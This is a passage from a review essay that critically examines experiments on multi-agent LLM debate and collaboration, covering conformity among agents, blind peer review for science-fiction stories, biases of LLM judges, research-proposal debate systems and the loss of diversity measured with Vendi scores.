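Pitre and colleagues report that their method reduced sycophancy by 7 to 30%. Without it, 21% to 42% of exchanges in debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini counted as sycophantic, depending on the questions. In groups that mixed Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o, accuracy was 80% on questions that ask for lists of books and 77% on trivia, compared with 63% and 43% without the rewriting step.

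These gains are large, but they are weak evidence about conformity, because an agent that receives the calculations in order is more likely to get the sum right whether or not it tends to copy. Pitre and colleagues also attribute part of the fall in sycophancy to shorter debates, which leave fewer chances to copy. The method does show that some apparent conformity begins with an unclear question, as it did on the ransomware panel.

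### Training critics to use peers' answers

MADA-RL, a method by Pulici and colleagues, trains the model instead of restricting exposure. Three generator agents answer a mathematics question. Three critics then read the question and all three answers, and each writes its own answer. A critic has no earlier answer to abandon, but it can still adopt the generators' majority answer.

In training, a critic's score depends on how well the generators did:

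score = 2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average correctness) + length term

The score is meant to reward critics for correcting the generators instead of repeating them. Correctness is 1 or 0, and the length term, which adds or subtracts at most 0.5, favours short correct answers. Without the length term, a critic scores 2 if it is right when all three generators are wrong, 0 if it is right when all three are right, and −2 if it is wrong when all three are right.

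The subtraction probably doesn't achieve this. For any given question, a right answer scores two points more than a wrong one, however well the generators did. In this kind of training, subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the critic's answer mainly changes how noisy the learning is and has little effect on what the critic learns.

The results fit this doubt. Training raised the average accuracy of a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) from 39.9% to 41.9% on five sets of mathematics questions. With critics trained in the standard way, accuracy was 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance. Pulici and colleagues rely more on how often critics corrected the generators' consensus, which they did on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model. But this figure leaves out the right answers that critics changed to wrong ones, so we can't tell from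 it whether they judged their peers' answers better. Training critics on peer answers is still a sensible idea, but this experiment is weak evidence that it reduces conformity.

### What could work for open-ended tasks

Removing labels requires no answer key and takes almost no extra work, so it is easy to apply to story writing. It works best for choosing a final story, because agents can compare three unlabelled stories without being told which is theirs. It works less well for revision, because C needs its own draft labelled in order to improve it and may otherwise simply merge all three. In revision, the user can hide who wrote each critique and leave the agent's own draft marked.

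Limiting who reads whom also looks promising, because similarity is as easy to measure between stories as between solutions. The trained part of DEAR is harder to reuse, since its training relied on correct answers, and Wu and colleagues leave generative tasks to future work. They found that it transfers to some extent. After training only on mathematics, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on common misconceptions from 72.0% to 76.0%, while training on question answering raised it to 83.5%.

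For stories, a fixed rule may be enough. The user could let each agent read only one peer per round, or keep the agent with the unusual idea away from the others' drafts until it has revised once. The user could also show each agent only the peers whose work is least like its own. Judges can have the same protection if each scores the stories without seeing the others' scores.

This approach has some support outside quiz questions. Wu and Ito argue in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* that agents that exchange information but decide separately keep some of their differences, and that this helps a group explore new strategies when its environment changes. Adapting to change is a different task from writing a good story, but early agreement can harm performance on both.

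The two-call version of rederiving could work for stories almost unchanged. Before C reads any feedback, it can write down what its story is meant to do and which passage is weakest. It then accepts only objections that point to something specific, such as the lamp that would show up in the ship's power records. This rule may lead C to reject valid criticism, because a critic may be right that a story is dull without being able to name the sentence that makes it dull.

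A user can adopt ConsensAgent's check for copying without its prompt rewriter. If C's revision suddenly resembles A's story much more than C's first draft did, the software can flag the revision and restore the first draft. The rewriter assumes a single correct answer, and Pitre and colleagues warn that their method may not suit creative tasks. The prompt for the starship story leaves open what is in the compartment. A rewriter trained to remove ambiguity might well specify the contents, giving all three agents the same idea before they start writing.

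Training critics is the hardest remedy to transfer because it needs a score for every answer. An LLM judge could score stories, but the critics would then learn what that judge scores highly, and might conform to the judge instead of their peers.

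## Results on stories and proposals

Open-ended work has no right answers to count, so most experiments on it rely on an LLM judge. Some add computed measures of novelty or a small panel of human readers.

In the first experiments on group creativity, models produced lists of ideas. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Discussion*, argued that debate suits factual questions because agents check existing answers, whereas creative work needs agents to build on one another's ideas. Each agent plays a role, such as a futurist or a "Visionary Millionaire". The agents are told that they are in a group discussion, add to one another's responses for several rounds, and then present a final list of creative answers.

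The tasks, such as finding uses for a fork or improvements to a bicycle, came from creativity tests for people. ChatGPT and human raters judged the answers, and those from discussion scored higher than those from a single agent or from the debate method of Du and colleagues. A list of uses for a fork needs no plot or characters, so this result gave a reason to try discussion on stories but did not show that it would improve them.

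### Five designs for one story

Li and colleagues compared discussion and debate with their own method, blind peer review, in which agents critique one another's drafts and then revise alone. They also tested a single agent that wrote once and a teacher agent that advised several writers. Each design produced stories of about 300 words for 100 science fiction prompts. The main writer was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and every group had three writers and worked for three rounds.

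GPT-4o scored each story three times, from 0 to 5, on five qualities: use of scientific ideas, logic, depth of character, world-building, and ethical or philosophical themes. The table shows the average of the five scores, along with four measures of novelty.

| Design | Judged quality | Standard deviation of scores | Surprisal | Word novelty | Sentence novelty | Added range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
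| Single agent | 3.54 | 1.11–1.14 | 0.476 | 2.233 | 0.345 | 0.0138 |
| Teacher | 3.64 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.509 | 2.356 | 0.393 | 0.0160 |
| Debate | 3.74 | 0.21–0.37 | 0.540 | 2.501 | 0.424 | 0.0175 |
| Discussion | 3.84 | 0.25–0.55 | 0.584 | 2.597 | 0.435 | 0.0208 |
| Blind peer review | 4.00 | 0.22–0.34 | 0.573 | 2.638 | 0.441 | 0.0211 |

Blind peer review scored highest on all five qualities. Its lead over discussion was 0.30 points on world-building and 0.27 on ethical themes, but only 0.11 on logic, 0.06 on characters and 0.04 on scientific ideas. With 100 stories and this much spread in the scores, the last two differences could easily be due to chance.

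Li and colleagues chose three agents and three rounds based on trials of blind peer review alone, so the choice may have favoured that design. In those trials, scores for scientific ideas and logic still rose slightly until the fourth round. Debate may work best with a different number of rounds, since it did best after a single round in the translation experiments of Liang and colleagues.

The first critique may bring most of the benefit. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when one model edited another's story, the first revision brought by far the largest gain. But the editor that wrote the critiques also gave the scores, and some stories reached 100% after two or three rounds, so further revision could not raise their scores.

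### What the novelty measures capture

*Surprisal* measures how improbable the writer model finds its own words. For a story of *L* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

S = −(1/L) Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to token xⱼ after reading everything before it. Discussion beat blind peer review here by 0.011, but stories within each design varied by about 0.3, so this is effectively a tie.

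The other three measures compare the stories with 1,003 classic science fiction novels. *Word novelty* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], where p(x) is the share of word x in the story and q(x) its share in the novels. It is high when a story often uses words that are rare in the novels. For *sentence novelty*, software represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, finds the most similar passage in the novels, and subtracts the similarity from 1. *Added range* is how much the collection's spread of meanings increases when the story is added. Blind peer review scored slightly higher than discussion on all three.

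Li and colleagues warn that random text can also score well on such measures. Short texts tend to have a higher divergence too, because they use fewer different words. Li and colleagues asked every design for about 300 words but don't report the actual lengths. The measures don't compare the new stories with one another, although Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, found that debate makes separate runs more alike.

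Readers may not value this kind of novelty either. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had 115 people rate 200 short stories, half by humans and half by language models. Perplexity, which is calculated from surprisal, correlated weakly and negatively with almost all the ratings. An index of how little a story's phrasing overlaps with text on the web correlated with rated creativity at 0.07. Li and colleagues' figures therefore show that the group stories were less like old novels, but not that readers would find them more original.

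### Which part of blind peer review helped?

Li and colleagues credit the higher quality scores to critiques of specific drafts, and the greater novelty to hiding the revisions. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, because the discussion group had neither critiques of specific drafts nor hidden revisions. A fair test would add a group that exchanges the same critiques but also sees the revised stories. If that group's stories scored as well as those from blind peer review, hiding the revisions would be unnecessary.

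Agents in debate had no personas, unlike those in blind peer review and discussion. This difference may also explain some of the gap between debate and the other two.

The reviewers' instructions covered world-building, consistency of the speculative ideas and depth of character, all of which the judge scored. Agents in discussion had no such checklist, so blind peer review may have scored higher partly because the writers learned from the reviews what the judge would look for.

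The single agent was a weak baseline because it wrote only one draft, while Li and colleagues estimate that blind peer review took nine times as much compute. They didn't test a single agent that revised its own story repeatedly, or one that wrote several stories for a judge to choose from. They also don't say how they turned a group's three final stories into one score. If they chose the best of the three, part of the gain would come from having more stories to choose from.

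The single agent's scores also had a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with roughly 0.3 for blind peer review. Averaging three independent stories per prompt would reduce the single agent's standard deviation only to about 0.65, so something else must have contributed. A very small model probably fails completely on occasion, for example by stopping mid-story, and a group has several chances to fix the story.

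A few such failures could explain most of the difference in quality. Suppose 9 of the single agent's 100 stories scored 0 and the other 91 averaged 3.89, varying as little as the group's stories. The overall mean would be 3.54 and the standard deviation about 1.1, as in the table. Blind peer review would then improve an ordinary story by about 0.1 points rather than 0.46, and a user could get most of the benefit by rerunning the model whenever it produced a broken story. This is a guess, because the paper gives only means and standard deviations, but reading the lowest-scoring stories would show whether it is right.

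### Larger and smaller writers

Li and colleagues also report that a group of small models can outperform a larger model working alone. Blind peer review with Llama 3.2 1B averaged 3.73 for quality, compared with 3.54 for a single agent with Llama 3.2 3B. With Qwen 2.5, the 1.5-billion-parameter group scored 3.37 and the single 3-billion-parameter agent scored 3.18. The Llama group also scored higher than the single agent on word novelty, sentence novelty and added range, but the Qwen group scored lower on sentence novelty (0.329 against 0.346).

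These groups were not cheaper. Nine times the compute on a model one third the size still comes to about three times as much.

GPT-4o was the strongest writer in the experiment and averaged 4.13 with blind peer review. But the experiment had no GPT-4o agent working alone for comparison, so this score doesn't show whether peer review helped. The evidence that blind peer review improves stories comes entirely from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which make mistakes that current leading models rarely make.

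### What human readers judged

Nine students rated the stories that Llama 3.2 3B had written with blind peer review, using the same five criteria as the judge, GPT-4o. The students' average for each criterion was within 0.02 points of GPT-4o's. Across individual stories, correlations between the students' average and GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.61 to 0.69.

This supports GPT-4o's scores for blind peer review, but not its ranking of the five designs, because the students read no stories from the other four. GPT-4o could agree with people about the blind peer review stories and still underrate stories produced by discussion. To test the ranking, readers would need to compare stories from different designs without knowing which design produced each story.

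*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) includes a small test of this kind. Language models repeatedly give their characters the same few names, such as Elara and Elias. In one of the methods tested, a reviewer agent checks each story against a database of names already in use and asks for a rewrite if a name is too common. This reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from about 7% to 1%.

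Three readers, one of them the first author, compared 12 pairs of stories with and without this reviewer. In 9 pairs, a majority agreed on which story they would rather read, and in 8 of those they chose the reviewed one. This was the only significant result among nine such comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the reviewer may have helped because it knew the names in earlier stories, which the writer did not. The peers in Li and colleagues' experiment had only another opinion of the same draft.

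### Where LLM judges go wrong

Judges tend to favour text from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families compare answers by smaller members of the same families. Each judge favoured its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Much of this seems to come from familiarity. Judges can predict their own family's text more easily, and accounting for this shrank the effect by 61%.

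The bias may be smaller with other models and tasks. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family by 2.8. A majority vote among judges from different families reduces this bias further.

Li and colleagues suspect that this bias raised GPT-4o's scores for its own stories, because those stories had weaker novelty scores. They may be right, but GPT-4o is also a better writer than a 3-billion-parameter model. Family preference can't explain their ranking of the five designs, because Llama wrote all of those stories.

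The order in which a judge sees the answers is another source of error. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped. GPT-4o scored each story separately, which avoids this problem.

A judge may rate creativity differently from human readers, which is harder to rule out. When Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, it gave all 100 AI-written stories a perfect 5 for creativity, so its scores can't be used to rank ways of producing them. People gave these stories an average of 3.27 and the human-written ones 3.16, a difference that could be due to chance.

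The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for richness of detail, while people's were more closely related to novelty, surprise and value. If GPT-4o's creativity scores also depend on detail, they would favour any design that adds material with each revision, even if readers found the result no more creative.

A similar mismatch appears in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific literature. Experts ranked the human-written drafts first, but an LLM judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. Higher ratings mean more wins in direct comparisons.

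Judges do better on simpler questions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) checked 100 samples against criteria such as completeness, genre and tone. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%), though it did slightly worse on criteria related to quality. A judge is therefore more useful for finding unfinished stories than for choosing the most original of three finished ones.

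### Debating a research proposal

In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on a different open-ended task. Their system, InsightAgents, collects papers on a research topic, summarises three lines of work, and gives each summary to a different "expert" agent. The experts rank anonymous research problems, then debate how to solve the winning one while a moderator maintains a shared draft. A separate critic sees the draft and a summary of the discussion, but not the full debate. The experts all work on one text, so they do not revise independently.

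One debate was about how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Expert C proposed limiting how far an uncertain preference may change a reply. Expert B objected that confidence wasn't enough, since the system might be confident about a preference that was out of date. After the critic reviewed a vague first draft, Expert A divided the limit into four levels, and the final proposal explained what the chatbot could do at each one.

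Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write proposals on 100 topics in language research. They compared InsightAgents with three existing systems that used the same model: AI Scientist-v2, Chain of Ideas and ResearchAgent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the proposals in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives results against AI Scientist-v2, the strongest competitor, and for a version of InsightAgents without debate. Ties count as half a win.

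| Quality | InsightAgents' wins over AI Scientist-v2, GPT judge | Same, Claude judge | Wins without debate over the full system, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 89.0% | 93.0% | 19.2% |
| Significance | 74.0% | 80.8% | 40.0% |
| Feasibility | 26.0% | 16.0% | 51.7% |
| Clarity | 77.0% | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| Expected effectiveness | 88.0% | 83.8% | 11.7% |
| Average | 70.8% | 61.5% | 33.0% |

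Both judges preferred InsightAgents overall but found its proposals harder to carry out. The chatbot proposal, for instance, called for about 250 constructed test cases and 400 drawn from existing data, with three people to label cases and three more to rate outputs. Nobody ran the proposed studies, so "expected effectiveness" is the judge's prediction.

Judges favoring their own model family is unlikely to explain these results, because GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for every system and the Claude judge also put InsightAgents first. The judges didn't simply reward length either, since the longer proposal won less than half of the decided comparisons on every quality. Two human researchers who ranked proposals on 10 topics also put InsightAgents first on average. They agreed in only 44% of comparisons, mostly because one of them often declared a tie.

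The test without debate is the closest to a comparison with self-revision. A single agent received all three summaries, wrote a proposal, criticised it and revised it. It averaged 33.0%, where 50% would mean no difference, which suggests that debate helped, especially with novelty. Removing the literature search made little difference (49.5%).

But the single agent had to do all this in one response, whereas the full system used about 21 model calls to choose a problem and develop the proposal. The test also covered only 30 topics and had one judge. Giving the single agent 21 turns to criticise and revise its proposal would show whether the benefit came from debate or just from the extra calls.

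Spending more did not guarantee a better proposal. ResearchAgent, which revises one proposal with feedback from five reviewing agents, costs 10.9 cents per topic, slightly more than InsightAgents at 10.4 cents. InsightAgents won 89.5% of comparisons with it according to the GPT judge and 86.8% according to the Claude judge. This is some evidence that debate works better than reviewer feedback at about the same cost, although the two systems also differ in their prompts and their use of the literature. AI Scientist-v2 came second at 0.3 cents, so InsightAgents' budget for one topic would have paid for about 30 of its proposals, from which a judge could have picked the best.

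GPT-5.6 Luna is recent but cheap, at $0.20 per million input tokens. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026 to write the stories or proposals, so the size of any benefit for those models is unknown.

### Adversarial review of technical documents

In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) told the reviewers, instead of the writer, to be hostile. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote a technical document, and two other models reviewed it. One played devil's advocate on the engineering, and the other was a "proposal destroyer" that looked for crashes, data loss and security gaps. If the writer rejected a suggestion, a model other than the reviewer that made it settled the dispute. The writer then revised the document. The process ran for two rounds.

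Zhou and colleagues ran each of five tasks five times. DeepSeek, which was also the writer, gave the full system an average score of 26.2 out of 50, compared with 23.8 for a single draft, a gain of 10.1%. The second judge, which was also one of the reviewers, found a gain of 2.7%, which was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the true effect lies between the two figures, but both judges were part of the system and may share a bias, and human readers might put the effect outside that range.

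The effect depended heavily on the task. By DeepSeek's scores, security audits improved by 27.6%, code by 20.8% and system designs by 15.6%. Reviews of proposals hardly changed, and requirements analysis got 7.5% worse. That last task required the writer to cover everything a customer had asked for, but the devil's advocate recommended cuts, such as removing a module for analysing users' sentiment. The completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. Telling this reviewer to look for missing requirements instead reduced the damage, but the single draft still scored higher.

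Another likely cause is that the reviewers saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document, perhaps 500 words. They may have judged some parts unnecessary because they couldn't see how the later text used them. Anyone who tries this design should give reviewers the whole text and tell them whether to look for things to cut or things to add.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare their system with self-revision. The system cost seven times as much as a single draft, and they did not test how well DeepSeek would do by checking its own work on the same budget.

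## Whether exchange narrows the range of ideas

A user who wants one story about the starship mechanic may be happy with whatever a group of agents produces. The stories also need to differ when a user runs the group five times to get five of them, or when a service answers the same request from thousands of people. If exchange leads every group to write about a stowaway, the five stories may each be well written but will share the same idea.

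*Novelty* scores, such as those for blind peer review, don't reveal this problem because they compare a story only with existing texts. *Diversity within a run* is how much the agents in one group differ, as when A and B have a stowaway and C has seedlings. *Diversity across runs* is how much a system's final outputs differ when it works on the same prompt again. A group that wrote the same strange story about seedlings every time would have high novelty but no diversity across runs.

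### Counting different ideas

Most research on this question uses the Vendi score, which *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapted from a measure ecologists use for the number of species in a habitat. The score is the "effective number" of different texts in a set. A set of *n* texts scores 1 if all are identical and *n* if all are unrelated. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) lists several other effective-number measures.

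To calculate the score, software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists to give each pair of texts a similarity, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. These similarities form a square table with one row and one column per text. Dividing the table by *n* and calculating its eigenvalues gives *n* numbers λ that add up to 1. The more evenly they share that total, the more varied the texts are. The score is

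V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2.

| Similarity of the two texts | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | about 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Three stories, two identical and one unrelated, score 1.89. The score is slightly below 2 because one of the two ideas appears more often than the other.

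Scores are comparable only between sets of the same size measured with the same software. They also don't reflect quality. Five pages of unrelated nonsense would score close to 5, and Friedman and Dieng advise measuring quality as well. The score does seem to match what people mean by variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), five experts compared sets of research proposals, and in 87% of cases the set they judged more diverse also had the higher Vendi score.

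### Debate on four creative tasks

Nguyen and colleagues measured both quality and diversity across runs. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were to propose a research idea from a single keyword, write an argumentative essay, solve a household problem with a few given objects, and write creative pieces such as poems and letters. Each task had 250 to 300 prompts.

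In the debates, five copies of a model each wrote an answer and then revised it over two rounds after reading all the others. Another copy of the same model acted as judge and chose the best final answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a single agent, with self-revision, and with "voting", in which the judge chose from five independent first drafts. They ran every method 15 times per prompt and calculated the Vendi score for groups of five outputs, so the highest possible score is 5. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, rated the outputs' quality. The table gives the results for research ideas.

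| Method | Quality, Qwen | Diversity across runs, Qwen | Quality, Gemma | Diversity across runs, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.5 | 2.54 | 75.3 | 2.69 |
| Self-revision | 69.7 | 2.59 | 81.8 | 2.72 |
| Voting | 67.2 | 2.58 | 76.3 | 2.66 |
| Debate | 74.0 | 2.47 | 82.5 | 2.44 |
| Debate with professional personas | 72.2 | 2.58 | 81.9 | 2.70 |
| Creative-MAD | 71.5 | 3.04 | 82.2 | 3.51 |

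(Creative-MAD is Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which the next part but one describes.)

Debate had higher quality scores than self-revision and voting for both models on all four tasks. It also had the lowest diversity in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions were in creative writing, where debate tied with voting for Qwen, and self-revision's diversity was 0.01 lower than debate's for Gemma. Voting was about as diverse as a single agent, so something about the exchange, not the judge's choice, explains the loss of diversity.

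Three annotators compared 120 pairs of outputs, each with one from debate and one from a single agent or self-revision. The judge agreed with the annotators' majority in 81% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. This makes the quality gains fairly credible, although debate also produced three times as many drafts as voting.

### How large the loss is

For Qwen3-8B, diversity was only slightly lower than with a single agent. On research ideas, it fell from 2.54 to 2.47. If all five ideas in a set were equally similar to one another, their similarity would have risen from about 0.675 to 0.69, which a reader would hardly notice. For Gemma, diversity on the same task fell from 2.69 to 2.44, equivalent to a rise in similarity from about 0.645 to 0.70. On the other three tasks, diversity fell by no more than 0.07 for either model.

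Debate produced less diverse ideas than a single agent in all eight comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The direction still depends somewhat on the software used to measure similarity. When Nguyen and colleagues measured Qwen's research ideas again with four other programs, three also showed a small loss of diversity, but with the fourth, debate scored slightly higher than the single agent (2.36 against 2.33).

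The case against debate is clearest for Gemma's research ideas, where debate lost the most diversity and gained the least quality over self-revision (0.7 points). A user who wanted several different ideas from Gemma might well prefer self-revision, though the judge favoured debate more strongly when it compared outputs in pairs.

The size of the loss varied between two further models. On research ideas, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 3.19 to 2.72, while Qwen3-32B's fell only from 2.73 to 2.69. Four models are too few to tell whether larger ones lose less, and all four are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

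The length of the debate and the size of the group also matter. With five Qwen agents, each further round improved quality and reduced diversity:

| Rounds of debate | Quality of research ideas | Diversity across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 2.38 |

One round of debate did not reduce diversity compared with a single agent, but its quality was no better than self-revision's. Using fewer agents looks like a better option. Three agents that debated for two rounds reached a quality of 73.8, almost the same as five agents, with a diversity of 2.54. Seven agents scored 0.4 points higher in quality than five, but diversity fell to 2.42.

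The loss of diversity also disappeared when agents spoke in turn, so that each could read what earlier speakers had written in the same round. Diversity then matched the single agent's scores exactly, at 2.54 on research ideas and 1.52 on household problems, and quality was higher than with either a single agent or the ordinary debate. Debate in turns therefore avoided the trade-off, although Nguyen and colleagues present this test as evidence that the trade-off doesn't depend on how agents take turns. The test does show that their own method still adds diversity under this arrangement.

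Mixing models had a larger effect than any of these settings. With agents from five model families, debate still reduced diversity on research ideas, from 3.41 under voting to 3.29, but the mixed group remained far more diverse than five copies of Qwen. Part of this difference may come from the judge choosing answers from different models in different runs.

### Thinking styles and distant peers

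Nguyen and colleagues designed Creative-MAD to keep the quality of debate without the loss of diversity. It changes an ordinary debate in two ways.

Each of the five agents has its own fixed thinking style, which its prompt repeats in every round. The styles focus on logical structure, emotional meaning, hidden contradictions, analogies with distant subjects, and what would work in practice. For the mechanic's story, the emotional style might produce a question about what the compartment means to a woman who has been away from home for years, and the practical style might produce one about who built it.

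Each agent also reads only the two of its four peers whose current answers are least similar to its own. If four agents write about a stowaway and one writes about seedlings, each of the four will probably read the seedlings story. The fifth agent reads two stowaway stories instead of four, so the majority looks smaller.

Averaged over the four tasks, Creative-MAD produced 26% more diversity across runs than ordinary debate with Qwen and 23% more with Gemma. Professional personas such as economist, doctor and historian helped less, restoring diversity only to roughly the level of a single agent. Agents with these personas became similar during the debate about as fast as agents without personas.

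Nguyen and colleagues also tested the choice of peers separately. They kept the thinking styles and let each Qwen agent read the two most similar peers, two random peers or the two most distant ones. The diversity of research ideas was 2.75, 2.88 and 3.04 respectively, compared with 2.47 for ordinary debate, and quality hardly changed. Reading the most similar peers therefore kept about half of the gain over ordinary debate, and reading random peers, which requires no measurement of similarity, kept nearly three quarters.

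In a small human check, two annotators each compared 20 sets of five outputs from Creative-MAD with 20 sets from ordinary debate, without knowing which was which. They judged Creative-MAD more diverse for 35 of the 40 prompts. On quality, they preferred Creative-MAD 9 times and ordinary debate 10 times, and called the other 21 pairs a tie. Each prompt had only one annotator, so it's unclear how often two people would agree. The check also didn't include outputs from a single agent working alone, so it supports Creative-MAD as a remedy but not the claim that debate reduces diversity.

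Some of the added variety came from answers that ignored the task. One prompt asked how to carry an antique lamp that was too big for a backpack, using the backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. Creative-MAD produced a meditation that began "The lamp is not too big, it is too valuable" and never explained how to carry it. Another prompt asked for a haiku and got an essay about haiku. Adding an off-task answer like these to four sensible ones raises the Vendi score. The extra diversity also sometimes came with lower quality, as when Qwen's quality score for research ideas fell 2.5 points below its score under ordinary debate.

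If a story has few fixed requirements, this drift may be harmless or even welcome. But if the prompt requires the mechanic to feel suspicion and rebellious glee, a user should check for both before counting a strange story as a gain.

### Does agreement within a run mean repetition across runs?

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that less diversity within runs necessarily reduces diversity across them. If this were true, repeated runs could produce different stories only if the agents in a group were kept different from one another.

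As a simple counterexample, suppose that five groups write the mechanic's story and each ends in complete agreement. The groups settle on a stowaway, seedlings, a stolen map, an illegal distillery and a sleeping robot, respectively. The Vendi score is 1 within every run, the lowest possible value, but 5 across the five runs if the stories are unrelated.

The proof starts with agents in each run becoming more alike, which leaves the judge a narrower pool to choose from. It then concludes that the final outputs of different runs must become more similar. That follows only if the pools of all the runs shrink towards the same place, which is an unstated assumption. The rest of the proof correctly shows the undisputed point that the Vendi score falls to 1 as the outputs of different runs become identical.

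Diversity within runs doesn't guarantee diversity across them either. Every group could finish with three different stories, and a judge biased toward stories about stowaways could still pick one each time.

Whether the hidden assumption is realistic depends on how a group reaches agreement. Suppose that 60% of a model's first drafts have a stowaway and 40% have seedlings. If five agents always adopt the idea that most of them started with, they end with a stowaway in about 68% of runs, so seedlings become rarer. If they instead adopt the idea of one agent chosen at random, they end with a stowaway in 60% of runs, the same as a single agent. Both methods always end in complete agreement, but only following the majority narrows the range of stories.

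Conformity therefore probably links the two kinds of diversity, at least when copies of one model share a favourite idea. The debate prompt may also link them, because it included instructions to filter out clichés and combine the best elements of the other answers into a stronger concept. Groups following these instructions could produce similar blends even without deferring to a majority. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a debate without these instructions, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

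Their measurements suggest that something like the assumption held for their models. When they plotted the outputs of five ordinary debates by meaning, the debates overlapped in one dense region, while the outputs of five Creative-MAD runs lay further apart. These results come from particular models and prompts, so they can't show that the same must happen in every debate.

Chen and colleagues observed diversity within sessions and diversity across sessions moving in opposite directions. They had groups of agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, discuss 20 research topics in 50 sessions each. Within a session, the agents settled on a general direction while their proposals spread out around it from round to round. Across sessions, many of the group designs produced tightly clustered proposals, which a user who watched only one session would not have seen.

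The roles that agents played strongly affected the diversity of their ideas. Groups of early-career researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08 across runs, while groups of experts from different fields had 4.65. (These scores aren't comparable with those of Nguyen and colleagues, which cover much smaller sets.) An LLM judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. When all agents spoke as equals, senior personas produced more diversity than junior ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the expert groups' lower diversity to deference to authority, and conclude that expertise narrows the range of ideas only in combination with hierarchy.

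They also tried two ways of delaying agreement. Having agents write separately before any discussion gave the most diversity at the start, as the human research on nominal groups would suggest. Splitting agents into subgroups helped diversity recover midway and kept more criticism going in the later rounds. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven helped very little, raising the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

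### Five ways to discuss the news

Jiang and colleagues measured how much agents within one group come to resemble one another, not whether separate groups repeat the same ideas. Five GPT-4o-mini agents with fixed personas discussed 40 short news items based on Reuters reports, on subjects such as floods, vaccine approvals and a rocket launch. For each item they discussed causes, consequences, reactions and possible responses. Each discussion started afresh and had four stages, the first of which came before any exchange.

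Software split every text into single claims, such as "the flood closed two roads". An agreement score between 0 and 1 measures how far agents made the same claims and took the same position on them. A separate measure is the number of distinct claims in the whole group.

Jiang and colleagues compared free discussion with four structured methods, including Delphi and brainwriting. They ran each structured method in a bare form, which mainly controls who reads what, and in a full form, which also includes instructions to preserve or add differences.

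| Method | Agreement, average | Agreement, first to fourth stage | Distinct claims, average | Distinct claims, first to fourth stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.371 | 0.222 to 0.501 | 13.46 | 15.56 to 10.84 |
| Delphi, bare | 0.497 | 0.378 to 0.620 | 10.88 | 12.28 to 8.56 |
| Delphi, full | 0.275 | 0.260 to 0.285 | 14.92 | 14.10 to 14.60 |
| Brainwriting, bare | 0.302 | 0.362 to 0.286 | 14.31 | 12.44 to 14.03 |
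| Brainwriting, full | 0.172 | 0.250 to 0.161 | 18.18 | 14.88 to 17.60 |

On average, bare Delphi produced more agreement and fewer distinct claims than free discussion. This seems to count against anonymous feedback, because a moderator's summary appears to have made agents more alike than open conversation did.

The Delphi agents already agreed more than the free-discussion agents at the first stage, when nobody had read anything from a peer. Agreement then rose by 0.242 under bare Delphi and by 0.279 in free discussion, and both groups lost 30% of their distinct claims. So anonymous pooling narrowed the discussion about as much as free conversation did, and none of Delphi's lead in agreement came from the exchange. The prompts told agents the name of the method they were using, which may have contributed to the difference at the first stage.

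A similar caution applies to the nominal group technique, in which agents write ideas alone and then discuss the pooled list. Its bare form had the highest average agreement of all, at 0.518. But its rules allowed new claims only at the first stage, so the number of distinct claims could hardly have grown.

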